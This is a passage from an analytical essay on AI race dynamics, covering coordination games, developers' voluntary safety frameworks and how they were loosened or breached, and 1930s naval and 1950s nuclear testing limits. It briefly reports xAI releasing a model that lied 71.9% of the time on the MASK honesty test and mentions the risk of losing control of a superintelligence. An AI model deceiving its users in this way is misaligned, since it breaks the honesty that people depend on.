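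The students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but bought about half as many chips, with group totals averaging below 80 instead of above 150. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least what they had pledged, while most of the others bought less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain the difference. If a group is five chips short of a known threshold, one member can save €15 by spending €5. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer spends €1 on the chip and gets back a €0.05 payment and a reduction in risk worth €0.15. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group would gain if everyone kept buying, but each member gains by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A known threshold turns it into a stag hunt by making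 each person's contribution decisive.

With these payoffs, the range would have to narrow from 100 chips to about 16 before an expensive chip was worth its price to the buyer. A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour did change sharply around such a dividing line. Still, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

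AI developers face the harmful kind of uncertainty. They don't know what level of capability would lead to a catastrophe, and they struggle to tell whether they have reached even the thresholds they set themselves, such as Anthropic's for automated research. A developer deciding whether to train one more model is like a student deciding whether to buy one more expensive chip. Holding back would reduce everyone's risk by a small, unknown amount, but the developer alone would bear the loss.

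More precise wording would help, but perhaps not much. The students respected the known threshold because crossing it cost them €15. A company can cross a threshold in its own document without losing anything, and the real danger may lie well short of that threshold or far beyond it. A written threshold could have the same effect as the known one in Magdeburg if companies that crossed it reliably lost something else, such as a licence or access to a market. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend that climate treaties include trade restrictions that cost a country more than it gains by staying out.

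The students in these experiments couldn't win anything by being first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a race. Its 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

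Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so on the last move. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though the evidence for this was weaker. These patterns came from exploratory analyses run after the main predictions failed, so they need to be tested again. Because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment also doesn't show how people would race towards a disaster that they would share.

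### Which game the developers are in

The January remarks by Hassabis and Amodei don't establish whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ in whether a developer would stop if it were certain that all the others had. Hassabis's answer suggests a stag hunt, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to give the same answer, since a rival's restraint is worth three points to it whether or not it stops too.

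Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the state that builds it first, that the race between states to build it must be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. They start from the premise of those who favour racing, that the first state to build it could overpower all the others. If so, rivals who see it coming have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state that avoided or survived such attacks would have to control a system stronger than any army, after developing it in a hurry. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project launched to defend democracy might end up destroying it. A state that understood these dangers would race only if it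 expected others to.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the point with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a joint race, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, but to match their text the 2 must go to the racer. A state should then hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one-ninth. This threshold is far lower than the two-thirds in the stag hunt above because the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and a joint race is much wider.

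Racing can still be rational despite the danger, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose the United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence, thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control. Going ahead carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so the United States goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping to an agreement. In this example, the United States would hold back if verification lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

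Leaders also have to believe in the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states choosing between a pause and a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe. Both pause if they both consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if neither does. In some cases between these, each will pause if it trusts the other, and in others the leader pauses while the straggler races to catch up. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, which is discouraging because three companies share the industry's lead. It weakens when coming second is less damaging, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible.

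Katzke and Futerman's argument is also harder to apply to a company deciding whether to release its next model, because the company is competing for customers and each release may add only a little to the risk. They themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this more gradual contest. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger until a firm gets ahead of the safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could strike at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's.

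Whether the firms can agree to slow down depends on how likely the disaster is. In the simplest model, it strikes at a fixed rate whenever the leading firm is past the safe level. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, meaning a joint slowdown to the speed of safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, and if it moved at nine-tenths of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

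Between the cut-offs, the firms are in a stag hunt. Below the lower one, both earn more when both race, so they aren't even in a prisoner's dilemma. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A risk can therefore be too small to make the firms hold back but still far too large for the public, and then the restraint would have to come from outside.

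The prisoner's dilemma weakens in this model because the firms can see each other and respond. In the one-off game, a developer that races alone gets its extra point before its rival can react. If the rival notices at once and speeds up too, racing gains little. Secrecy restores the incentive to race. Suppose the firms have agreed to develop at half speed, but one races for six months with a model it keeps internal. When the rival finds out, the firm that cheated has a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it can keep. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing works only if such delays are short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening them with an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee.

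Transparency can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop, where each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Firms that trust each other very little race until disaster strikes, while firms with somewhat more trust could agree to stop together on a fixed date. But if a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep going past that date and wait for proof, and if both do this, neither stops. Even faster detection can solve the problem, because a firm that stops first can count on a rational rival to notice and follow.

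These models leave two main explanations for companies that warn of grave danger but keep racing. They may be in a stag hunt and not trust each other enough to stop. Or they may think the danger to their own interests is smaller than their warnings suggest, in which case they would keep racing even if they trusted their rivals to stop.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

If developers are in a stag hunt, warnings about a race can be self-fulfilling. A developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back will hold back too. If a speech about the need to win lowers that estimate to 60%, the developer will race, and its rival will take this as proof that it was right to worry. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech would make no difference, because both would race anyway.

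Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so advocates who treat a rival's decision to race as a given are partly creating the threat they cite. They also think these advocates overestimate what the winner would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to encourage secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, secrecy lengthens the delay before anyone can detect cheating, which makes it harder for developers to slow down together later.

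Developers who fear being overtaken can point to real rivals. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered calls for a moratorium on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A developer that ignored such plans would risk the worst outcome in either game. But announcements like Wu's also lead others to expect a race, and his doesn't show what Alibaba would do if its American rivals stopped. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that actions would start a race even without such announcements, since its participants were responding to each other's moves.

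Developers may be playing different games. Suppose that five of them have stag hunt payoffs and would hold back if everyone else did, while a sixth has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless. The five will then race too, however much they trust one another. Talking to the sixth is unlikely to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication helped cooperative players to persevere, but committed free riders ignored it. An expected penalty above 1 would make the sixth developer hold back, and the other five could then safely hold back too. But it is hard to find out which developer needs the penalty, because each has reason to present itself as one of the five.

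## The argument that an open admission brings outside pressure

A developer that will race whatever its rivals do holds back only if racing costs it something, and the other developers have little power to impose that cost. Governments, courts, voters and employees have more. One hopeful argument holds that they would use it if several developers openly admitted going past their own limits. It has five premises:

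1. Developers that breach their safety frameworks will admit it.
2. Admissions by several of them will make it common knowledge that voluntary limits have failed.
3. The public and officials will care enough to act.
4. They have the means to act in time.
5. Their action will restore the limits and not replace them with weaker ones.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Even if one is false, outside pressure could still follow a leak or an accident.

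### Where the argument comes from

The people who promoted the first safety frameworks expected them to lead to laws. A week after Anthropic's first policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described voluntary commitments as a first step that would not be enough to contain the risk. METR said that a developer whose rivals pressed on despite the risk might continue too in some circumstances, but only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was "no longer safe" and that the catastrophic risk was immediate. It would also have to keep working with the authorities on limits for every developer, including itself.

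Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies (RSPs), wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they would make it less likely. He also thought a published policy would give outsiders something definite to criticise. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger similarly described governments using the companies' working system as a basis for "hard regulation".

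Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on if-then commitments, sketched a timetable for them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). More organisations would publish commitments over the next year or two, while companies learned which tests and safeguards were practical. Industry standards and outside audits would follow. Governments could begin to write regulations perhaps two years after he wrote, around September 2026. He did not expect voluntary promises to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and he wanted the law to be stricter than the rules companies would set themselves. He thought if-then commitments could win broad support because people who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, while people who doubted such models would ever arrive would be agreeing to little more than testing.

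When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, people argued over whether this had been the plan all along. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He said the goals were to push companies to develop safeguards faster, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build common knowledge about the risks. A critic who replied to him recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company to the mast.

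The documents support Karnofsky's account of the advocates, since METR in 2023 and Karnofsky himself in 2024 both allowed for a developer to carry on if its rivals would not hold back. But Anthropic's first policy was stricter, with an exception only for extreme emergencies, which supports the critic's account of the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He has also given up part of METR's original plan. He still thinks regulation is necessary, but he doubts that in today's politics a company could bring it about by declaring that it was going ahead unsafely.

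### Why several admissions differ from one

Suppose one of five developers admits breaching its own safety limits. Its customers can move to the other four, a regulator can single it out, and its rivals can advertise that they kept their word. Most people will conclude that something is wrong with that company. If four of the five admit a breach, customers can move to only one developer that hasn't, and punishing one of the four mostly sends its business to others that did the same thing.

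A hypothetical example with five developers shows how quickly the likelier explanation changes as more of them breach their frameworks. An observer initially thinks the industry's incentives are equally likely to be sound, giving each developer a 20% chance of a breach, or bad, giving each an 80% chance. If exactly one developer breaches its framework, the odds are 64 to 1 that the incentives are sound. If three do, the odds are 4 to 1 that the incentives are bad, rising to 64 to 1 if four do.

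This assumes that the observer knows about every breach and that the developers decide independently. If the four silent companies might be hiding breaches of their own, a single admission is much weaker evidence against the company that made it. If companies copy one another, four breaches are weaker evidence than four independent ones, although copying a rival's breach is itself a sign of competition.

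A public admission can also change what people do, even if it tells them nothing new, by making a fact common knowledge. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Imagine sixty legislators who would each vote to regulate AI developers, but who each think the other fifty-nine are unconcerned. Nobody proposes a bill, because a sponsor whose bill attracts no support wastes time and loses goodwill. If four companies admit on the front pages on the same day that their limits have failed, each legislator knows that the others have seen the news and can watch how they respond. The legislators are in a stag hunt of their own, and the news makes each of them more confident that the others would support a bill.

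A quiet disclosure would not have this effect. Anthropic's declaration in its share prospectus did not admit a breach, but an admission made in the same way might reach only investors' lawyers and a few specialists. A legislator who happened to read it could not assume that any colleague had read it too.

The developers would also see each other's admissions. A company that had been 70% sure its rivals would hold back would learn that they had not, and if it was in a stag hunt, it would now race too. Admissions could therefore make the race worse until somebody outside responded, so the speed of that response matters a great deal.

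### Pressure not to find a breach

An admission gives employees, customers and possibly courts a reason to act against a company, so its managers have a strong motive to conclude that no breach occurred. Karnofsky described this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the company's old policy, declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought could be extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant ability or that the safeguards were on track.

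Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He is not neutral, however. In an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His account of the pressure is more believable than his assessment of the calls because it doesn't flatter the company, though it also supported his case for the rewrite.

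Other developers have behaved as he would predict. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher draws on records from the Midas Project, which tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

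OpenAI and Google also argued that they had done all their rules required. In February 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cybersecurity. Critics read its framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving at that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The same month, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had run more.

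One answer to this problem is to require less of a company that admits it has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's new policy may have done for automated research. But this also weakens the outside pressure that an admission can bring. If a developer has promised to stop once it declares a threshold crossed, anyone can see that continuing breaks the promise. If it only has to publish a report, outsiders learn about the danger but have no broken promise to point to.

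Another reply to this argument is that outsiders don't always need the developer to admit a breach. They could challenge xAI because it had published both a numerical limit and a score above it. OpenAI's rule had no number, so the challenge turned into a dispute about wording. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle that dispute before the model shipped. A breach can therefore become common knowledge without the developer's cooperation, but only if the rule is precise and the evidence is public.

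### When breaches become normal

If developers repeatedly admit breaches, people may come to see them as ordinary. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some outsiders had stopped taking any developer's safety commitments seriously after Anthropic rewrote its policy. He also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Karnofsky expected that if a company had instead invoked its competitor clause, other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient, and that nobody would be concerned or do anything about it.

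People who become less worried in this way may be reasoning correctly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the thresholds mark a real danger or that they are far too cautious. Suppose also that each breach has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster if the danger is real, and no chance otherwise. This person should think the danger is 37% likely to be real after five breaches without a disaster, and 26% likely after ten.

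Applying this to AI is flawed because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Five releases that breached the limits without incident are poor evidence about a sixth that is much more capable. A regulator could accept this and treat the breaches as a trend to stop, but it would have to act on an argument about the next model when every earlier one had made the worry seem exaggerated.

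Karnofsky thinks developers will spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but nobody can yet make a widely convincing case that it is high. His example is AI help with biological weapons, where Anthropic had been in this position since it activated its Level 3 protections in May 2025. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for advocates to persuade governments.

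He fears that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund, by contrast, thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective action problem. The two views can be reconciled, since a costly pause can show that a company is sincere without showing that it is right.

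An admitted breach might bring outside pressure even in the grey zone, because voters can see that a company has broken a promise without understanding the biology of pathogens. Governments also don't have to wait for proof of high risk. Drug regulators require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe, and a legislature could similarly require AI developers to show that their risk is low. Karnofsky favours a system of this kind for the whole industry, but he says that advocates in 2023 overestimated how willing policymakers were to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

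### The charge of self-interested alarm

Officials may suspect that a company's admission is self-interested. In September 2026, the Associated Press examined what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their chief executives' calls for regulation and independent testing of the most advanced models. Its article, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), reported experts' view that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

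Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of threats to human existence distracted from harms already happening, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, saw a commercial motive. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' version of the article, quotes him as saying that the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. He said investors and chipmakers would see them as the safest bet, and smaller competitors would find it harder to grow.

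David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Sacks and other senior officials also called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve them instead of the public. Sacks had pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

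In response, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A warning can be true even if the company giving it has mixed motives. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposed concentrating control of AI in a few hands, told his followers that Dario Amodei was surely sincere in his proposals for regulation, and that they would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long term.

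Admitting a breach is also different from warning that AI is powerful. A chief executive who calls a product dangerously capable may attract investors, but one who says the company released it without the promised safeguards invites lawsuits and gives customers a reason to leave. The accusation that a statement is marketing is therefore much stronger against the general alarms of September than it would be against a detailed confession, and stronger still against a warning with no evidence outsiders can check.

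Officials would more easily trust an admission that an independent evaluator had confirmed, but they would first have to agree on who was independent. Anthropic had suggested METR, and according to Olson, sceptics in the industry objected to the many financial and personal ties between the two organisations.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. If every company has to stop where it is, the leaders keep their advantage. If every company has to stop at the same level of capability until it has the right safeguards, those behind can catch up to that level while the leaders wait. Karnofsky argues that the leading company is often the most credible one to propose a slowdown, since it isn't doing so because it is behind. Sacks objects that the leader also has the most to gain from a slowdown. A proposal that let rivals catch up would answer much of that objection.

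### Acting in time

The Carnegie Endowment paper set out a timetable for regulation, and by late 2026 some laws had passed, but not the ones it proposed. California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules requiring developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. In February, Karnofsky saw nothing close to regulation requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. He thought the prospects for strong regulation had been best in 2023, when prominent scientists had just begun to warn of catastrophe and the British summit was approaching.

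A legislature that starts work after the admissions will probably be late. If it takes two years to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force, Anthropic would publish four to eight Risk Reports in that time on its current schedule, and it could rewrite its own policy several times.

Preparation can shorten the delay. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to be able to hand its industry-wide list to a government that suddenly has the will to act. Under the system the list describes, a developer must argue convincingly that the risk is low, so legislators don't have to choose technical measures that may soon be out of date. A ready-made proposal saves drafting time, though a government would still have to pass it and find experts to judge the arguments. Courts, employees and customers can act without a new law, but they can't write a standard for the whole industry.

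The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason not to despair about slow institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread, and argue that AI's effects are limited by how fast people and organisations can change. They recommend that AI policy aim mainly for resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If they are right, governments may have more time than the companies' thresholds suggest. It may also be a mistake to spend most of that time restoring the thresholds instead of preparing hospitals, software companies and public agencies for the models that will cross them.

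Their argument works better for some dangers than for others. An employer's slow habits limit how fast AI changes its offices, but an attacker can use a model to break into those offices' computers without waiting for the employer to change. Resilience also takes years to build, and an enforced limit on developers could provide some of that time. Building resilience and limiting developers compete for political attention more than they conflict.

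### Getting weaker limits instead

Even a government that acts quickly may adopt rules that change little. Karnofsky observed that it is much easier to pass a law requiring what developers already do than one requiring something nobody does. In 2023, he hoped that governments with strong political will would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and add to them. With weak political will, those practices might be the best available. A company that loosens its framework before lawmakers act therefore lowers the standard they are likely to start from. Anthropic's industry-wide list partly avoids this because it still states the stricter standard, even though the company no longer promises to meet it alone.

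A law can end up weaker than the promise behind it, as happened in California. According to Gallagher, shortly before the state's law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor could find Anthropic in full compliance without learning whether it had kept its more demanding promises. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in within about 26 minutes at the annual revenue of nearly $20 billion that Gallagher cites.

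A weaker rule that applies to every developer can reduce risk more than a strict promise by one. Suppose five developers each contribute a fifth of the total risk. A strict safeguard that removes 90% of one developer's share cuts the total by 18%, while a weaker one that removes half of every developer's share cuts it by 50%. A government could therefore improve on the voluntary system without restoring the original limits, as long as the penalty for ignoring the rule is larger than the gain from racing.

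Gallagher points to financial auditing as a way to keep the companies from writing their own standards. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how developers should achieve them. These bodies could update technical rules faster than a legislature. But if developers could choose among them, each body would have a reason to be lenient to attract business, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

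## Naval and nuclear limits between states, 1936 to 1963

Countries accepted limits that depended on their rivals' actions decades before AI developers did. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty limiting the size of battleships, with exceptions in case another country built bigger ones. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement. Both limits failed when one country went ahead on its own. The naval powers never restored the original battleship limit, but the nuclear powers restored part of the testing ban in 1963.

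### Battleships and the escalator clauses

In the Washington treaty of 1922, the five leading naval powers limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. They also fixed the relative size of their fleets, allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain or the United States had. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. The New Zealand Herald's *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938) quotes Admiral Osami Nagano, who called it "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of permanent discontent. Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks in London on a replacement. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

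Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936, but Italy, also a party to the Washington Naval Treaty, did not. The new treaty limited individual ships but, unlike the Washington treaty, did not fix the size of fleets. Its two escalator clauses let the parties exceed a limit if other countries did not observe it. Both clauses appear in NavWeaps' transcript, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

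The treaty lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but the limit would automatically return to 16 inches for everyone if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the change by 1 April 1937.

Under the clause on size, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, any party could decide to exceed them as far as it thought its security required. A party that chose to do so had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and then consult them about keeping the departure small. Three months after the first such notice, every party was free to exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework is similar, but has no waiting period and no duty to consult.

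The limit on gun size was the first to fail. In a telegram to Tokyo, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, described the appeal that Britain was about to make to Japan. It would say that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had all accepted 14-inch guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether it wanted to be the only country opposed. Japan declined the limit on 27 March 1937, according to the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, in Hansard (1937), the record of British parliamentary debates. Five days later the limit reverted to 16 inches. The United States asked again in June, and Japan refused again. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that nothing had made the Japanese navy more willing to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

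Britain, which had pressed for the smaller guns largely to save money, was at a disadvantage because it moved early. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain had already chosen 14-inch guns for the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*, and those ships kept them. The United States had waited, and gave its next two battleships 16-inch guns.

The limit on size lasted another year because it was harder to show that Japan had exceeded it. A dispatch from December 1936, published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department, reported that naval attachés in Tokyo expected Japanese battleships of up to 50,000 tons. In February 1938, a member of Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons. Eden replied that Britain, France and the United States had sent notes to Tokyo on 5 February (Hansard, 1938). The three governments would resume their "liberty of action"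 unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded.

Japan refused a week later. In its reply, which Papers Past's *Details Refused* summarises from press telegrams, Japan complained about being accused of violating a treaty it had not signed. It also argued that if countries limited the size of each ship but not the number, they would make up for the lost quality by building more, which would favour the countries that could afford the most ships. Japan offered to discuss limits on numbers instead, but American officials thought it would insist on a fleet as large as theirs, which they would not accept. The two sides disagreed about what a fair limit was, so more trust alone would not have produced an agreement.

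The United States then had to explain why the clause applied, since it required a ship that exceeded the treaty limits. Hull (1938) admitted to the American embassy in London on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded them, but argued that Japan's refusal to provide information still affected American security. The United States used the clause on that basis.

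Britain and the United States announced on 1 April that they were invoking the clause, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). *The Times* of London saw a "bare possibility" that the three-month wait would make bigger ships unnecessary, as quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938). But within a week, the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to answer.

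The consultations did preserve an upper limit. Hull had wanted none, but on 30 June Britain, France and the United States agreed on 45,000 tons, a 29% increase, and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard, the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told the Commons that this was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the three could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European countries would too. Germany signed a matching protocol the same day. The Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), and Italy joined in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

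Six naval powers had now accepted a limit that the seventh, Japan, was already exceeding. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Rumours that Japan was exceeding the limit were correct, but the rumoured size of the ship was far too low. Because Japan kept the design secret, its rivals could not prove that they were entitled to respond or tell how large a response they needed.

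Outside pressure failed to restore the old limit, partly because the governments pressing Japan were its competitors. The only consequence Eden described to the Commons was that those governments would be free to build larger ships themselves, which meant joining the race. The notes also seem to have backfired. According to press reports from Tokyo, naval circles treated them as an affront, and officers who had been more moderate hardened their positions.

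Politicians in the United States also moved towards a larger navy. Senator William King's proposal for a new disarmament conference got little attention in Washington. The House of Representatives voted by 294 to 100 for a bill to expand the navy by a fifth, and President Roosevelt signed it in May 1938. Larger battleships cost taxpayers money, but in peacetime they didn't harm bystanders, who might otherwise have demanded smaller ones. In September 1939 Britain and France went to war with Germany, and the treaty allowed countries at war to suspend its limits altogether.

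### Three years without nuclear tests

Nuclear tests harmed bystanders. At the end of February 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what the testers had expected. Radioactive fallout, the dust that drifts down after an explosion, contaminated about 5,000 square miles at levels dangerous to human life. It also fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an essay with declassified American documents, describes the test and its fallout.

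The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed people's health, although its own studies had raised doubts. The main worry was strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into milk and other food and builds up in bones and teeth. In 1957, campaigners founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which had about 25,000 members within a year. In a Gallup poll that year, 63% of Americans favoured stopping tests if other countries did the same.

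In 1954 President Eisenhower, worried about his country's reputation, told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Soviet Union added to the pressure on 31 March 1958 by announcing that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. In April Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

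That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nearly all atmospheric tests and 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October. All three countries hurried to finish tests before then.

The Soviet Union broke the arrangement almost at once. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet testing had continued after the talks began. He said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would still not test "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would also stop, which it did. If the United States had resumed testing as quickly as Hull had used the escalator clause, the moratorium would have ended in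 its first week.

The testing moratorium survived two more shocks. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared on 29 December that the United States would be free to resume testing from the end of the year, but would announce any tests beforehand. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* shows that Christian Herter, who had replaced Dulles, wanted to continue the moratorium week by week without promising anything. In February 1960 France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert. The Soviet Union complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing, but none of the three countries resumed. A newcomer with one bomb was a much smaller threat to them than they were to each other, whereas in the earlier naval case Japan had been the American navy's main rival.

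By then, few people defended the moratorium in public. Time's *Nuclear Test Debate* reported in late 1959 that a year of the moratorium had passed with almost no public discussion until Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for testing to resume. By July 1961, Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one, according to Gallup.

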